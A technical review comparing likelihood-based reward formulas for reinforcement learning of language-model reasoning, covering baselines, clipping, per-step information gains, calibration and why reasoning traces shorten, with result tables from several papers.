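Subtracting the baseline removes the inflation. The bad trace no longer scores 0.90, and its gain is negative because it made the reference less likely. However, the gap between the traces is still 0.08, a tenth of what it would be without filler, so the dilution is unchanged.

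Subtracting a no-trace baseline removes the inflation completely only if the filler is as predictable without a trace as with one. A model trained to reason first may assign the filler a lower probability when it answers immediately. If each filler token's probability fell to 0.96 in the no-trace pass, the baseline would be 0.894 and the bad trace would have a gain of +0.007.

Subtracting the baseline does not change the advantages under RLOO and GRPO, because it shifts every reward in the group by the same amount. The answer term also stays the same if the program treats the baseline as a constant. The subtraction can help algorithms that do not compare traces within a prompt, such as the basic version of REINFORCE++, because it removes some of the differences between easy and hard references.

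### Clipping the gain at zero

RLPR and Native Reasoning Training (NRT), the method of Wang and colleagues, both clip negative gains to zero, which does change the advantages. In RLPR, Yu and colleagues argue that the reward depends on the question and the reference as well as the reasoning, so they subtract the no-trace baseline and clip the result to between 0 and 1, which they call debiasing. The upper limit has no effect because a mean token probability cannot exceed 1. Wang and colleagues use max(0, R − R_base), where R is the trace's score under whichever formula they are testing and R_base is the score with an empty trace.

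The table shows the effect on an invented group of four traces with a no-trace baseline of 0.60.

| Score | Gain | Clipped gain | Advantage without clipping | Advantage with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.20 | 0 | −1.37 | −0.76 |
| 0.55 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.34 | −0.76 |
| 0.65 | +0.05 | 0.05 | +0.34 | −0.15 |
| 0.80 | +0.20 | 0.20 | +1.37 | +1.68 |

Clipping gives the two traces below the baseline the same reward, so training discourages a slightly unhelpful trace as much as a badly misleading one. An empty trace would also get that reward. The third trace beats the baseline but still gets a negative advantage, because clipping has raised the group average.

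If no trace beats the baseline, every clipped gain is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the trace term, just as when every attempt fails under a verifier. RLPR's filter would also discard the prompt. If only one trace in a group of eight beats the baseline, it gets the maximum advantage of 2.65, however small its gain.

Early in training, many traces may fall below the baseline. Gurung and Lapata (2025) found in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* that an untrained model's plans made the real next chapter slightly harder to predict on average.

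Whether a trace falls below the baseline can also depend on the formula. In the earlier two-token example, moving from 0.8 and 0.5 to 0.95 and 0.38 raised the mean token probability but lowered the geometric mean. If the first pair were the probabilities without a trace, RLPR would reward the trace, while NRT with the geometric mean would set the trace's gain to zero.

When Yu and colleagues trained RLPR on the original score instead of the clipped gain, it scored 2.7 points lower on TheoremQA (55.4 to 52.7) and 2.4 lower on Minerva (56.5 to 54.1). If they standardised rewards within each group, as their remark about GRPO suggests, the subtraction alone cannot explain the loss. Clipping could explain it, either directly or by changing which prompts the filter removes. Chance may also have contributed, because a single evaluation on the 747 TheoremQA questions has a standard error of about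 1.8 points.

Wang and colleagues applied the same clip to every reinforcement learning method they trained, so their comparisons do not show its effect.

### Relative gains in story writing

Gurung and Lapata train a model to plan the next chapter of a novel. The model reads a summary of the story so far, character sheets, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the starting model then scores the real next chapter with and without the plan. The method is called VR-CLI, short for Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement, and it measures the percentage improvement in perplexity per token:

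I = 100 × (1 − perplexity with plan / perplexity without plan)

If the plan raises the mean log-probability by g, the improvement in VR-CLI is 100 × (1 − e^(−g)) percent, or about 100g when g is small. VR-CLI therefore normalises by length, because g is a change in a per-token mean. A 2% improvement is a gain of about 0.02 nats per token, or about 40 nats over a 2,000-token chapter.

The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 from 0.05% to 1%, 0.9 from 1% to 2%, and 1 at 2% or above. Gurung and Lapata chose these values to encourage large improvements while still rewarding promising plans early in training, when large improvements are rare. Before training, the average improvement was −0.06%.

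Because of the thresholds, both the baseline and the length normalisation matter even under GRPO. Dividing by the no-plan perplexity allows the same thresholds to be used for predictable and unpredictable chapters. Length normalisation makes it harder for a plan to earn a reward by settling one detail of a long chapter. If a plan raises the log-probability of one decisive token by 2 nats and changes nothing else, the improvement is 0.1% for a 2,000-token chapter, which earns a reward of 0.5, but only 0.04% for a 5,000-token chapter, which earns nothing.

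People who work in creative writing compared chapters in pairs. The estimated chance that they would prefer the trained 7-billion-parameter model's chapters was 76.5% against chapters written without a plan and 64.7% against chapters written from an untrained model's plan. Each estimate rests on about 20 comparisons. The perplexity improvement correlated with human preferences at 0.33 over 60 comparisons, so it is a real but weak guide to quality. The main experiments are not evidence for normalising by length, because they compare the trained planner with untrained and fine-tuned models, not with planners trained on other reward formulas.

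Subtracting a no-plan baseline also doesn't distinguish plans that help with this particular chapter from plans that would make any chapter more likely. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) therefore adds a contrastive term to VR-CLI that penalizes a plan for raising the likelihood of a random chapter from another book. This should discourage vague statements, such as that the chapter is interesting. It could also reduce the reward for matching the general tone of fiction. Matching that tone has a consistent effect on filler tokens, which subtracting the no-plan score doesn't remove.

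### Gains per reasoning step

A single gain for the whole trace does not show which part of it helped. To find out, the program can score the reference after every step. If S₀ is the score with no reasoning and S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the scores after three steps, the gains add up to the total gain:

(S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + (S₃ − S₂) = S₃ − S₀

The intermediate scores cancel, so this works for any of the five formulas. However, the formulas divide the credit between the steps very differently.

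Suppose a model has to identify a person, and the reference answer has ten tokens: the name, which is one token, and nine filler tokens. At first the model assigns about equal probability to a hundred people. The first reasoning step narrows them down to ten, the second to two, and the third leaves one very likely. The name's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.1, then 0.5, then 0.95, while each filler token stays at 0.99.

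| Reward | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | 2.30 | 1.61 | 0.64 | 4.55 |
| Mean log-probability | 0.230 | 0.161 | 0.064 | 0.455 |
| Geometric-mean probability | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Sequence probability | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| Mean token probability | 0.009 | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.094 |

Only a gain in total log-probability measures information about the reference. In information theory, an outcome with probability p has a surprise of −log p nats, and the information that evidence provides about the outcome is the reduction in that surprise. Narrowing a hundred equally likely names to ten provides log 10, or 2.30 nats (3.32 bits), whether or not the reference has filler around the name. The gain depends on the model's own probabilities and includes information about the reference's wording, so a step can also increase it by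 making a style token more likely.

With the mean log-probability, the gain is measured in nats per token. The reward for the first step is 0.230 here, but it would be 0.023 if the name were part of a 100-token reference, even though the step would rule out the same candidates. Multiplying the gain by the reference length recovers the information in nats.

Gains in mean token probability can't be interpreted this way. The third step earns five times as much reward as the first but provides less than a third as much information. The score starts at 0.892 because of the filler and cannot exceed 1, so the steps together can earn at most 0.108. If the name had started at a probability of one in a million instead of one in a hundred, identifying it would take far more information, but the most the steps could earn would rise only to 0.109.

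### Turn-by-turn gains for search agents

*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses gains like these to train models that answer questions by searching the web over several turns. Its method, IGPO, scores the reference answer after each turn. Since the model has not finished reasoning at that point, IGPO first adds a stock sentence saying that there is now enough information to answer. Each turn's reward is the change in the score since the previous turn. The final turn instead gets an outcome reward, the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference. The extra scoring adds less than 0.02% to the training time.

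The first version of the paper defines the score as the geometric-mean probability, while the version published at ICLR 2026 uses the mean log-probability. Both normalise by length, so neither reward is an amount of information in nats, despite the method's name. Standardising within the group makes the total and mean log-probability equivalent here too, but only if the gains are standardised separately from the outcome rewards. Otherwise, with the total log-probability, a longer reference would give the gains more weight relative to the outcome.

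The researchers compared several versions on seven question-answering datasets, using word overlap with the reference as the test score.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Turn gains only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both, gains in geometric-mean probability, standardised together | 47.6 | 58.7 |
| Both, gains in geometric-mean probability, standardised separately | 48.0 | 59.4 |
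| Both, gains in mean log-probability, standardised separately | 48.9 | 60.2 |

Switching from probabilities to logarithms added 0.9 points for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger one, much less than combining turn gains with the outcome reward did. Wang, Dai and colleagues attribute the improvement to numerical stability. Logarithms also give relatively more credit to early turns that make a very unlikely answer somewhat more likely, which may have helped. The team did not train a version with log-probabilities and joint standardisation, because the gains and the outcome rewards would have been on such different scales. They also did not compare the mean with the total, and the answers were only around ten tokens long.

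IGPO adds the standardised rewards of later turns to each turn's own. This matters in one of the paper's examples, where the question asks for the birthday of the mother of Augusta Marie of Holstein-Gottorp. The first search returns Augusta Marie's own birth date and gets a reward of −0.39. The second finds her parents (+0.45), and the third finds her mother's birth date (+0.78). These rewards cannot be gains in probability, because a probability that fell by 0.39 must have started at 0.39 or more, and the later gains would then take it to at least 1.23, which is above 1. Judged by its own reward, the first search looks harmful, perhaps because it showed the model a wrong date. With the later turns' raw rewards added, its return is +0.84, the total gain.

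But IGPO standardises the gains before adding them up, so the number of turns affects the result. Suppose the average gain in a group is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and two traces each gain 1.0 in total, one over two turns and the other over five. Counting only the gains, the first turn's advantage is (1.0 − 2 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 1.2 in the two-turn trace and (1.0 − 5 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 0 in the five-turn trace. When the average gain is positive, standardising therefore favours traces that reach the same total gain in fewer turns.

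Scoring every turn against a single reference can also penalize a correct search several times. One training question asks who wrote *Childhood*, with Leo Tolstoy as the reference answer. The model found a book of the same title by Nathalie Sarraute, who is also a valid answer, and the turn scored −0.81. The paper identifies ambiguous questions like this one as the main reason IGPO did worse than GRPO on 3.6% of test questions.

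Other methods for search agents use "information gain" for different quantities. *A²TGPO* (2026) bases it on a length-normalised probability of the answer. *CIGPO* (2026) defines it as the change in the log-probability of the whole answer, an amount of information in nats. *CIGPO* scores the answer with a frozen model, so the gains depend on the evidence found and not on what the model learns in training. It does not add later gains to earlier turns, so a first search like the one for Augusta Marie would keep its negative reward.

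### Scoring steps against a model solution

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, score most steps against a reasoning chain instead of the reference answer. The model sees the question and the correct answer and writes several candidate chains. The program keeps the well-formatted chain that gives the answer the highest total log-probability. It then splits each new trace into equal-sized steps and tests how well the trace so far predicts the rest of the chosen chain. The reward for step i is

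max over t of [ log π(sₜ | q, pᵢ) − log π(sₜ | q, masked pᵢ) ]

Here q is the question, pᵢ is the trace through step i, and sₜ is the part of the chosen chain from its step t to the end. The baseline is the score of the same text when the program masks the trace. The gain is in total log-probability, not divided by length.

Dividing by length could change which ending P2S uses, because the maximum compares endings of different lengths. Suppose a trace raises a 300-token ending by 0.05 nats per token and a 20-token ending by 0.4. The totals are 15 and 8 nats, so P2S uses the longer ending. With the mean, it would use the shorter one. GRPO removes the effect of length when every trace has the same reference, but it does not do so here because different traces can have different endings.

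Each reward compares everything written so far with a masked version, so it is also not a gain over the previous step, although Zhong and colleagues describe it as the information gained from the latest step. A useful first step can therefore raise the reward of every later step, and the rewards do not add up to the total gain.

The last step's reward is the total log-probability of the reference answer, with no baseline. P2S then averages the step rewards, giving later steps somewhat more weight. It uses this average only when every response in the group fails, and a badly formatted response gets −1. If the logarithms are not normalised, a well-formatted response can score below −1. For example, if four steps gain 1 nat each and the answer has a log-probability of −12, the published weights give about −1.8. But the step scores in the paper's case study lie between 0 and 1, so the program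 may rescale them.

On DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with P2S averaged 70.7% accuracy according to three language-model judges. It scored 68.4% without the step rewards and 68.0% when the steps had equal weight. Zhong and colleagues don't report a test of the total against the mean. Their version of RLPR scored 67.6%. They describe its reward as a sum of log-probabilities, but RLPR uses the mean token probability, so it is unclear which formula their version used.

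## What did a direct comparison on short and long answers find?

In February 2026, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, most of them at Meta FAIR, published the most direct comparison of these formulas so far. They trained the same models with the total log-probability, the mean log-probability, the sequence probability, the mean token probability and JEPO, on both short and long reference answers. With short answers, the trained models were about equally accurate when they gave their most likely answer, but their confidence differed widely. With long answers, training with the sequence probability hardly worked, while the other formulas gave results close to those of supervised fine-tuning.

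### The set-up

The comparison used two instruction-tuned models with about 3 billion parameters each, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. Each model was trained separately on each of four datasets.

| Dataset | Prompts | Reference answers | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Short final answers | About 7,000 |
| DeepScaleR | Mathematics problems | Short final answers | About 39,000 |
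| Alpaca | General instructions | Mostly long responses | About 50,000 |
| NuminaProof | Theorems to prove | Full proofs | About 50,000 |

Each batch had eight questions. For short answers, the researchers ran every reward except JEPO with 32 traces per question and again with 4. They ran JEPO only with 4, because its group reward is harder to compute efficiently for large groups. For long answers, they used 4 traces per question. All rewards except JEPO used RLOO, with AdamW and gradient clipping, and every likelihood reward kept its answer term.

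One baseline was supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to give the reference answer with no reasoning. The other, for short answers, was ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of 100 for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so 1.6 would be marked wrong if the reference was 8/5. Some of the improvement over the untrained models may therefore come from learning how the references are written.

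### Accuracy on short answers

The table gives the percentage of problems solved with greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most likely token at each step. These runs used 32 traces per question, and the reinforcement learning results are averages over two random seeds.

| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 21.2 | 10.1 | 14.0 |
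| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.4 | 18.3 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.7 | 55.9 | 28.6 | 38.3 |
| Total log-probability | 43.3 | 56.8 | 32.4 | 37.9 |
| Mean log-probability | 43.7 | 56.1 | 32.2 | 38.1 |
| Sequence probability | 44.2 | 56.5 | 31.8 | 38.7 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0 | 57.4 | 30.8 | 39.2 |

Averaged over the four columns, the likelihood rewards score almost the same, between 42.5 and 42.8. The right-or-wrong reward averages 41.4, and most of the gap comes from Llama on DeepScaleR. Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that every likelihood reward beat the right-or-wrong reward at this group size, but for Qwen on DeepScaleR both log rewards scored slightly lower than it did. The reported spread between seeds is often around 1 point and reaches 2.4, so most of the differences within a column could be due to chance.

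The mean token probability came first in both Qwen columns, but it beat the sequence probability by at most 1 point. Yu and colleagues reported a 22-point gap in RLPR's ablation, and the much smaller gap here supports the suspicion that training broke down in their run.

### Sampled answers and perplexity

The rewards give different results when the model samples its answer at temperature 1, drawing each token according to its own probabilities. They also give different perplexities, where lower is better. A perplexity of 1.55 corresponds to a geometric-mean token probability of 0.65, and a perplexity of 5.85 corresponds to 0.17.

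| Training | Qwen, MATH: sampled success | Perplexity | Llama, DeepScaleR: sampled success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 55.4 | 8.25 | 28.5 | 16.89 |
| Sequence probability | 53.3 | 5.85 | 28.5 | 10.28 |
| Mean token probability | 47.3 | 1.97 | 21.7 | 3.71 |
| Mean log-probability | 42.5 | 1.64 | 18.3 | 2.32 |
| Total log-probability | 44.2 | 1.55 | 18.0 | 2.30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.0 | 1.99 | 5.1 | 2.74 |

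For the other two pairs of model and dataset, the log rewards also have the best perplexity and the lowest sampled success of the reinforcement learning methods, and the mean token probability falls in between on both measures. For Qwen on MATH, sampling instead of greedy decoding lowers success by 12.7 points when the reward is the total log-probability, but by only 3.1 points when it is the sequence probability.

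Accuracy can improve while perplexity worsens, or the reverse. Training Qwen on DeepScaleR with the right-or-wrong reward raised greedy success from 14.0% to 38.3% but worsened perplexity from 13.1 to 34.9. Supervised fine-tuning produced models with low perplexity that solved fewer problems than the untrained models did with reasoning.

### Why log rewards discourage confident errors

Suppose a model's reasoning reaches the right answer 60% of the time, and otherwise the right answer is one of four equally likely alternatives. Each answer is a single token. The model can hedge, giving its conclusion a probability of 0.6 and each alternative 0.1, or be confident, giving its conclusion 0.99 and each alternative 0.0025.

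| | Hedging model | Confident model |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy success | 60% | 60% |
| Sampled success | 40% | 59.5% |
| Average log-probability of the right answer | −1.23 | −2.40 |
| Perplexity | 3.4 | 11.1 |

Sampled success equals the average probability of the right answer. That average keeps rising until the model gives its conclusion a probability of 1, so a probability reward favours the confident model. The average log-probability is highest when the model gives its conclusion a probability of 0.6, the rate at which it is right, so a log reward favours the hedging model. A model whose probabilities match its success rates is called calibrated.

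Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain their results in the same way. Only a log reward rises much when a very unlikely right answer becomes slightly more likely, so models trained with it learn to leave some probability on every plausible answer. They do not measure calibration directly, and perplexity also depends on how often the model is right. But this explanation does predict the pattern they found, equal success rates under greedy decoding with very different perplexities.

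The mean token probability also rewards confidence but had much better perplexity than the sequence probability, so rewarding confidence does not fully explain the results. One possible reason for the difference is that the sequence probability stops training the later tokens of a reference once the first token is very unlikely, because its sensitivity to each token's probability is the product of the other tokens' probabilities. The mean token probability keeps training the later tokens even when the model gets the beginning wrong.

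The study also averages the probability of the reference over 32 traces before taking the logarithm, and the results fit the idea of confident traces that disagree with each other. For Qwen on MATH, this averaging raises the mean log-probability from −1.77 to −1.03 for the model trained on the sequence probability, but only from −0.44 to −0.39 for the one trained on the total log-probability. The model trained on the mean token probability goes from −0.68 to −0.42, almost level with the models trained on log rewards. Much of its deficit in perplexity therefore comes from single traces that led it to commit to a wrong answer.

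### JEPO's results

The results with groups of 4 show how JEPO compares with the other methods. The table averages over the four model-dataset pairs, and its last two columns give mean log-probabilities.

| Training | Greedy success | Sampled success | One trace | Averaged over 32 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 39.8 | 35.8 | −2.56 | Not reported for all |
| Sequence probability | 39.9 | 35.4 | −2.45 | −1.37 |
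| Mean token probability | 39.8 | 30.5 | −1.24 | −0.71 |
| JEPO | 40.6 | 31.2 | −1.18 | −0.68 |
| Mean log-probability | 40.2 | 26.7 | −0.94 | −0.66 |
| Total log-probability | 39.4 | 26.5 | −0.80 | −0.66 |

JEPO has the highest average greedy success, but its lead is small compared with the spread between seeds. Its sampled success is higher than that of the total log-probability in all four pairs, by 4.6 points on average.

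JEPO's group reward probably explains this. Suppose four traces each lead the model to a different answer, and the right one gets a probability of 0.99 after one trace and 0.001 after the other three. The four log-probabilities average −5.18, but the logarithm of the average probability is −1.39. If the model instead hedges and gives the right answer a probability of 0.25 after every trace, both measures equal −1.39. JEPO therefore doesn't heavily penalize confident traces as long as one in the group is right, whereas the plain total log-probability does.

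This may settle a disagreement with Tang and colleagues, who found plain log-probability rewards weaker than JEPO on MATH. Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute that finding to sampling at temperature 1, and their own results fit this explanation. They conclude that JEPO's extra complexity isn't justified in their setting. JEPO is designed to raise the logarithm of a probability averaged over traces, yet it did no better than the total log-probability reward on the 32-trace version of that quantity in any of the four pairs.

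They also say that JEPO clearly improves on the perplexity of supervised fine-tuning, but this holds only after averaging over many traces. With one trace, JEPO's perplexity was worse in all four pairs, for example 3.41 against 2.62 for Llama on MATH.

### Long answers

There is no accuracy to report for Alpaca and NuminaProof, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues measure only how well each model predicts 1,000 held-out references. The table shows the mean log-probability of each reference, averaged over answers. Higher (less negative) values are better.

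| Training | Llama, NuminaProof | Qwen, NuminaProof | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2871 | −1.1838 | −1.3493 | −1.3968 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.1127 | −1.0172 | −0.9381 | −0.8905 |
| Total log-probability | −1.1124 | −1.0174 | −0.9397 | −0.8903 |
| Mean log-probability | −1.1175 | −1.0235 | −0.9449 | −0.8933 |
| JEPO | −1.1104 | −1.0218 | −0.9443 | −0.8976 |
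| Mean token probability | −1.1157 | −1.0217 | −0.9513 | −0.8989 |
| Sequence probability | −1.2859 | −1.1862 | −1.5772 | −1.2982 |

Training with sequence probability as the reward left both models almost unchanged on proofs, as expected, because this reward is practically zero for any long text. On Alpaca, it made Llama worse and improved Qwen by 0.10 nats per token, a fifth of the improvement from the log rewards. Alpaca includes some short responses, which may have supplied nearly all of the training signal. In their survey, Yang and colleagues also call log-probabilities more practical than sequence probabilities for long references.

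All the other rewards came within 0.014 nats per token of supervised fine-tuning. The mean token probability usually did slightly worse than the total log-probability, but it did a little better than the mean log-probability on proofs. So the long-answer results are strong evidence against multiplying probabilities, but only weak evidence that taking logarithms is better than averaging the probabilities.

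Matching supervised fine-tuning is also a modest achievement, because that baseline needs no reasoning traces. By the end of training, the traces had shrunk to a few tokens, so the models were doing little more than answering directly. Tang and colleagues did beat supervised fine-tuning with JEPO on long answers, but they trained about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. No one judged the quality of the responses that Kwiatkowski and colleagues' models wrote, and two models can predict references equally well but still write answers of different quality.

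### Why the sum and the mean nearly tie

In every pair with groups of 32, the total and the mean log-probability differ by less than 1 point in greedy success. This is surprising at first, because RLOO does not cancel the factor n. There are several possible reasons, but the study does not test them.

References within a short-answer dataset probably have similar lengths, so clipping and Adam remove most of the difference between mean and total log-probability as rewards. Long answers probably vary more in length, but once the reasoning traces have shrunk, mostly the answer term remains. Both rewards then amount to supervised fine-tuning, with answers weighted equally under the mean and tokens weighted equally under the total.

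The tie is not quite exact, as the total predicted the references better than the mean on all four long-answer pairs, by 0.003 to 0.006 nats per token. This is odd because the metric uses the same weighting as the mean. The total also had lower perplexity in all eight short-answer comparisons, counting both group sizes. These comparisons share models and data, and the long-answer results have no error bars, but it is unlikely that the total came out ahead in all twelve by pure chance.

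For short answers, the penalty for drifting from the original model could explain the gap, since dividing the reward by n makes that penalty relatively stronger. The long-answer runs had no such penalty, but the total may have gained from counting every token equally, as supervised fine-tuning usually does. Under the mean, a few short answers can make the gradient noisier. The effect is tiny in any case, because 0.005 nats per token changes perplexity by half a percent.

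The near-tie may not carry over to other settings. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained on one dataset at a time, so they never mixed six-token answers with thousand-token ones. The two rewards should differ most in such a mix. They also used only 3-billion-parameter models.

### Later and contrary results

Piao and Park repeated part of the short-answer comparison in May 2026 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO and greedy decoding. The total log-probability reward and a right-or-wrong reward had nearly identical averages in mathematics and science, but results on individual tests were mixed. The log-probability reward scored 3.5 points higher on GPQA-Diamond and 2.5 points lower on AMC23. It scored 0.4 to 2.9 points higher on all four general tests. These results agree with Kwiatkowski and colleagues' finding that the log reward does not reduce accuracy under greedy decoding, although Piao and Park report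 no repeated runs.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) report a less favourable result for likelihood rewards in *Escaping the Verifier*. They use these rewards as a baseline for their own method, in which a critic compares the model's answers with an expert's. For each task, they tried the total log-probability and the negative perplexity and reported whichever did better. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the baseline beat supervised fine-tuning but fell far short of training with a verifier.

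| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 39.4 | 44.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.7 | 39.0 | 42.3 |
| Likelihood reward | 37.7 | 43.1 | 49.3 |
| Verifier | 50.9 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

On Countdown, where the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, training with the likelihood reward scored 2.2%, compared with 2.0% for the untrained model, 40.7% for supervised fine-tuning and 57.7% for training with the verifier. Cai and colleagues suspect that the starting model's reasoning and probabilities were too poor to learn from. Using a single reference is also a problem because the same solution can be written in several ways. If the reference is (8 − 2) × (5 − 1), a trace that reaches (5 − 1) × (8 − 2) is correct but gets a low reward because it makes the reference string unlikely.

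In poetry writing, the likelihood reward raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from GPT-5, acting as judge, only from 35.0 to 36.4 out of 100, while supervised fine-tuning reached 53.7. In the long-answer results above, by contrast, log rewards matched supervised fine-tuning. The answer term, which trained the models of Kwiatkowski and colleagues to imitate the references directly, may explain the difference. Cai and colleagues describe the log-probability simply as a scalar reward, which suggests that they trained without an answer term. Their model would then have learned about the reference poems only through its traces.

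That cannot explain the DeepMath gap, since Piao and Park also trained without an answer term and matched their right-or-wrong baseline. Reference length might explain it. *SoftmaxGRPO* (Hernandez, Koo and colleagues, 2026) uses many of the same tasks and baselines, and its DeepMath demonstrations are complete worked solutions. If the likelihood reward scored whole solutions in both papers, the result is better evidence about long references than about short final answers.

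Hernandez and colleagues report the same likelihood-reward scores as Cai and colleagues on Countdown and DeepMath, to the decimal, so those figures are not independent evidence. They add a new result on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, where the likelihood reward scored 71.2%, compared with 68.3% for supervised fine-tuning and 73.5% for GRPO with a verifier. With 1,319 test questions, the 2.3-point gap between the likelihood reward and the verifier has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Like Cai and colleagues, they report only the better of two likelihood rewards for each task, so neither paper adds evidence on whether to divide by the reference length.

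## Why do reasoning traces get shorter under some of these rewards?

At the start of training, a model often predicts a reference answer better after a short trace than after a long one, so rewarding traces for making the reference likely trains the model to write less. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments, traces got shorter under the log rewards on every dataset. They grew back on mathematics problems with short answers but almost disappeared when the answers were long. When Wang and colleagues trained on long answers, traces collapsed under the mean token probability but stayed long under the geometric mean.

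### Trace lengths on long and short answers

The table gives the average trace length in tokens after training on long answers. The count includes formatting tokens, so a model that writes no reasoning has a trace length of 5.

| Training | Llama, NuminaProof | Qwen, NuminaProof | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 474 | 226 | 134 | 84 |
| Total log-probability | 9 | 5 | 14 | 17 |
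| Mean log-probability | 9 | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| Mean token probability | 9 | 10 | 9 | 15 |
| JEPO | 34 | 14 | 15 | 17 |
| Sequence probability | 470 | 225 | 59 | 17 |

With traces this short, training is practically supervised fine-tuning. For the Llama model trained on proofs with total log-probability as the reward, it no longer mattered which trace the model wrote. Averaging the reference's probability over 32 traces gave the same score as using one trace, to four decimal places.

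The sequence probability reward kept traces long on the proofs only because the models learned nothing there. On Alpaca, which includes some short responses, it shortened the traces, and Qwen's became as short as they did under the log rewards.

On short-answer mathematics, traces got shorter early on under the log rewards, then grew back. They did not shorten under the sequence probability, the mean token probability or the right-or-wrong reward. With 32 traces per question, the final traces under the log rewards averaged between 299 and 533 tokens, about as long as under the other rewards. On DeepScaleR, the total log-probability produced the longest traces.

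### Shorter traces scored better from the start

Kwiatkowski and colleagues suspected that the untrained models predicted answers better without a long trace before the answer because they had learned to answer directly. They sampled 1,000 traces for each of 100 prompts from the untrained Llama model and measured how trace length correlated with the score of the reference answer. They calculated the correlation across all the traces pooled together, and also within each prompt, averaging those results over prompts.

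| Dataset and score | Pooled correlation | Average correlation within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| NuminaProof, log-probability | Slightly positive | Clearly negative |
| MATH, log-probability | Negative | Negative |
| MATH, sequence probability | Slightly negative | Slightly positive |

The correlations within prompts match what happened early in training, while the pooled correlations have the wrong sign in the first and third rows. The pooled correlations are misleading because prompts differ in both difficulty and typical trace length, an instance of Simpson's paradox. Suppose one prompt has traces of 100 and 200 tokens, with mean log-probabilities of −1.5 and −1.6, and an easier prompt has traces of 300 and 400 tokens, with mean log-probabilities of −1.0 and −1.1. For each prompt, the shorter trace scores higher, but the correlation between length and score across all four traces is +0.79.

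Training responds to the comparison within prompts, because RLOO and GRPO both subtract an average over traces for the same prompt. We can work out the effect on length in a simplified case. Suppose a training step changes each trace's probability by a proportion η·A, where A is the trace's reward minus the prompt's average and η is a small step size. The prompt's average trace length then changes by

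η · Cov(R, L),

where the covariance between reward R and length L is taken over traces for that prompt. If GRPO standardises the rewards, this becomes η times the correlation times the standard deviation of the lengths. Differences between prompts drop out entirely. For a long proof, the sequence probability is almost zero after every trace, so its covariance with length is almost zero too, and under RLOO the traces stay as they were.

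A model can therefore improve its score just by dropping its trace. Yang and colleagues warn in their survey that apparent gains from likelihood rewards may partly reflect shorter traces.

### Why traces might recover on short answers only

Kwiatkowski and colleagues say they cannot fully explain the dip and recovery in trace length. One of their suggestions is that long traces take longer to improve, because it is harder to tell which of their many tokens helped. Short traces would then be better until long ones caught up. But they point out that this does not explain why trace length dips under the log rewards and not under the sequence probability.

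Traces may get shorter because log rewards penalise confident errors heavily. Suppose a short trace leaves the right answer with a probability of 0.1. A long trace commits the model to one answer, so the right answer gets 0.9 if the reasoning is correct and 0.001 if it is not. Under a probability reward, the long trace is better on average if its reasoning is correct more than 11% of the time. Under a log reward, it has to be correct more than 68% of the time. An untrained model's accuracy on long traces may well fall between these two figures, in which case log rewards would favour short traces and probability rewards would favour long ones.

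Training can change this by making the reasoning correct more often and by teaching the model to leave some probability on other answers. If the right answer gets 0.05 instead of 0.001 after incorrect reasoning, the log reward's threshold falls from 68% to 24%, and long traces improve the reward again. No one has tested this explanation.

Traces may help much less on proofs. The Llama model trained on the sequence probability still wrote 470-token traces for proofs, but averaging over 32 of them improved its score by only 0.0009 nats per token, compared with 0.65 for the Llama model trained the same way on MATH. Different traces evidently made little difference to how well the model predicted a proof, so the trace term provided little training signal except in favor of shorter traces. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also suggest that the model can reason internally while writing a long answer,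 but may need a written trace for a short one.

### Attempts to keep the traces long

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three remedies on long answers. Two of them were a stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, and the penalty for short traces described earlier, with minimum lengths from 100 to 500 tokens. Both kept the traces from vanishing, but the reference answers became less probable as the penalties grew. If long traces had only needed time to improve, the penalty for short traces should have helped.

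The third remedy was a warm start. To get the original Llama model used to having a trace before the answer, the researchers sampled traces from it and fine-tuned it to predict the reference proofs after them, without training it on the traces. When they then trained it with the log rewards or JEPO, its traces settled at 100 to 200 tokens. This supports the idea that having a trace initially makes the proof harder to predict. But the model predicted proofs only about as well as one trained by supervised fine-tuning, so the longer traces brought no measurable benefit.

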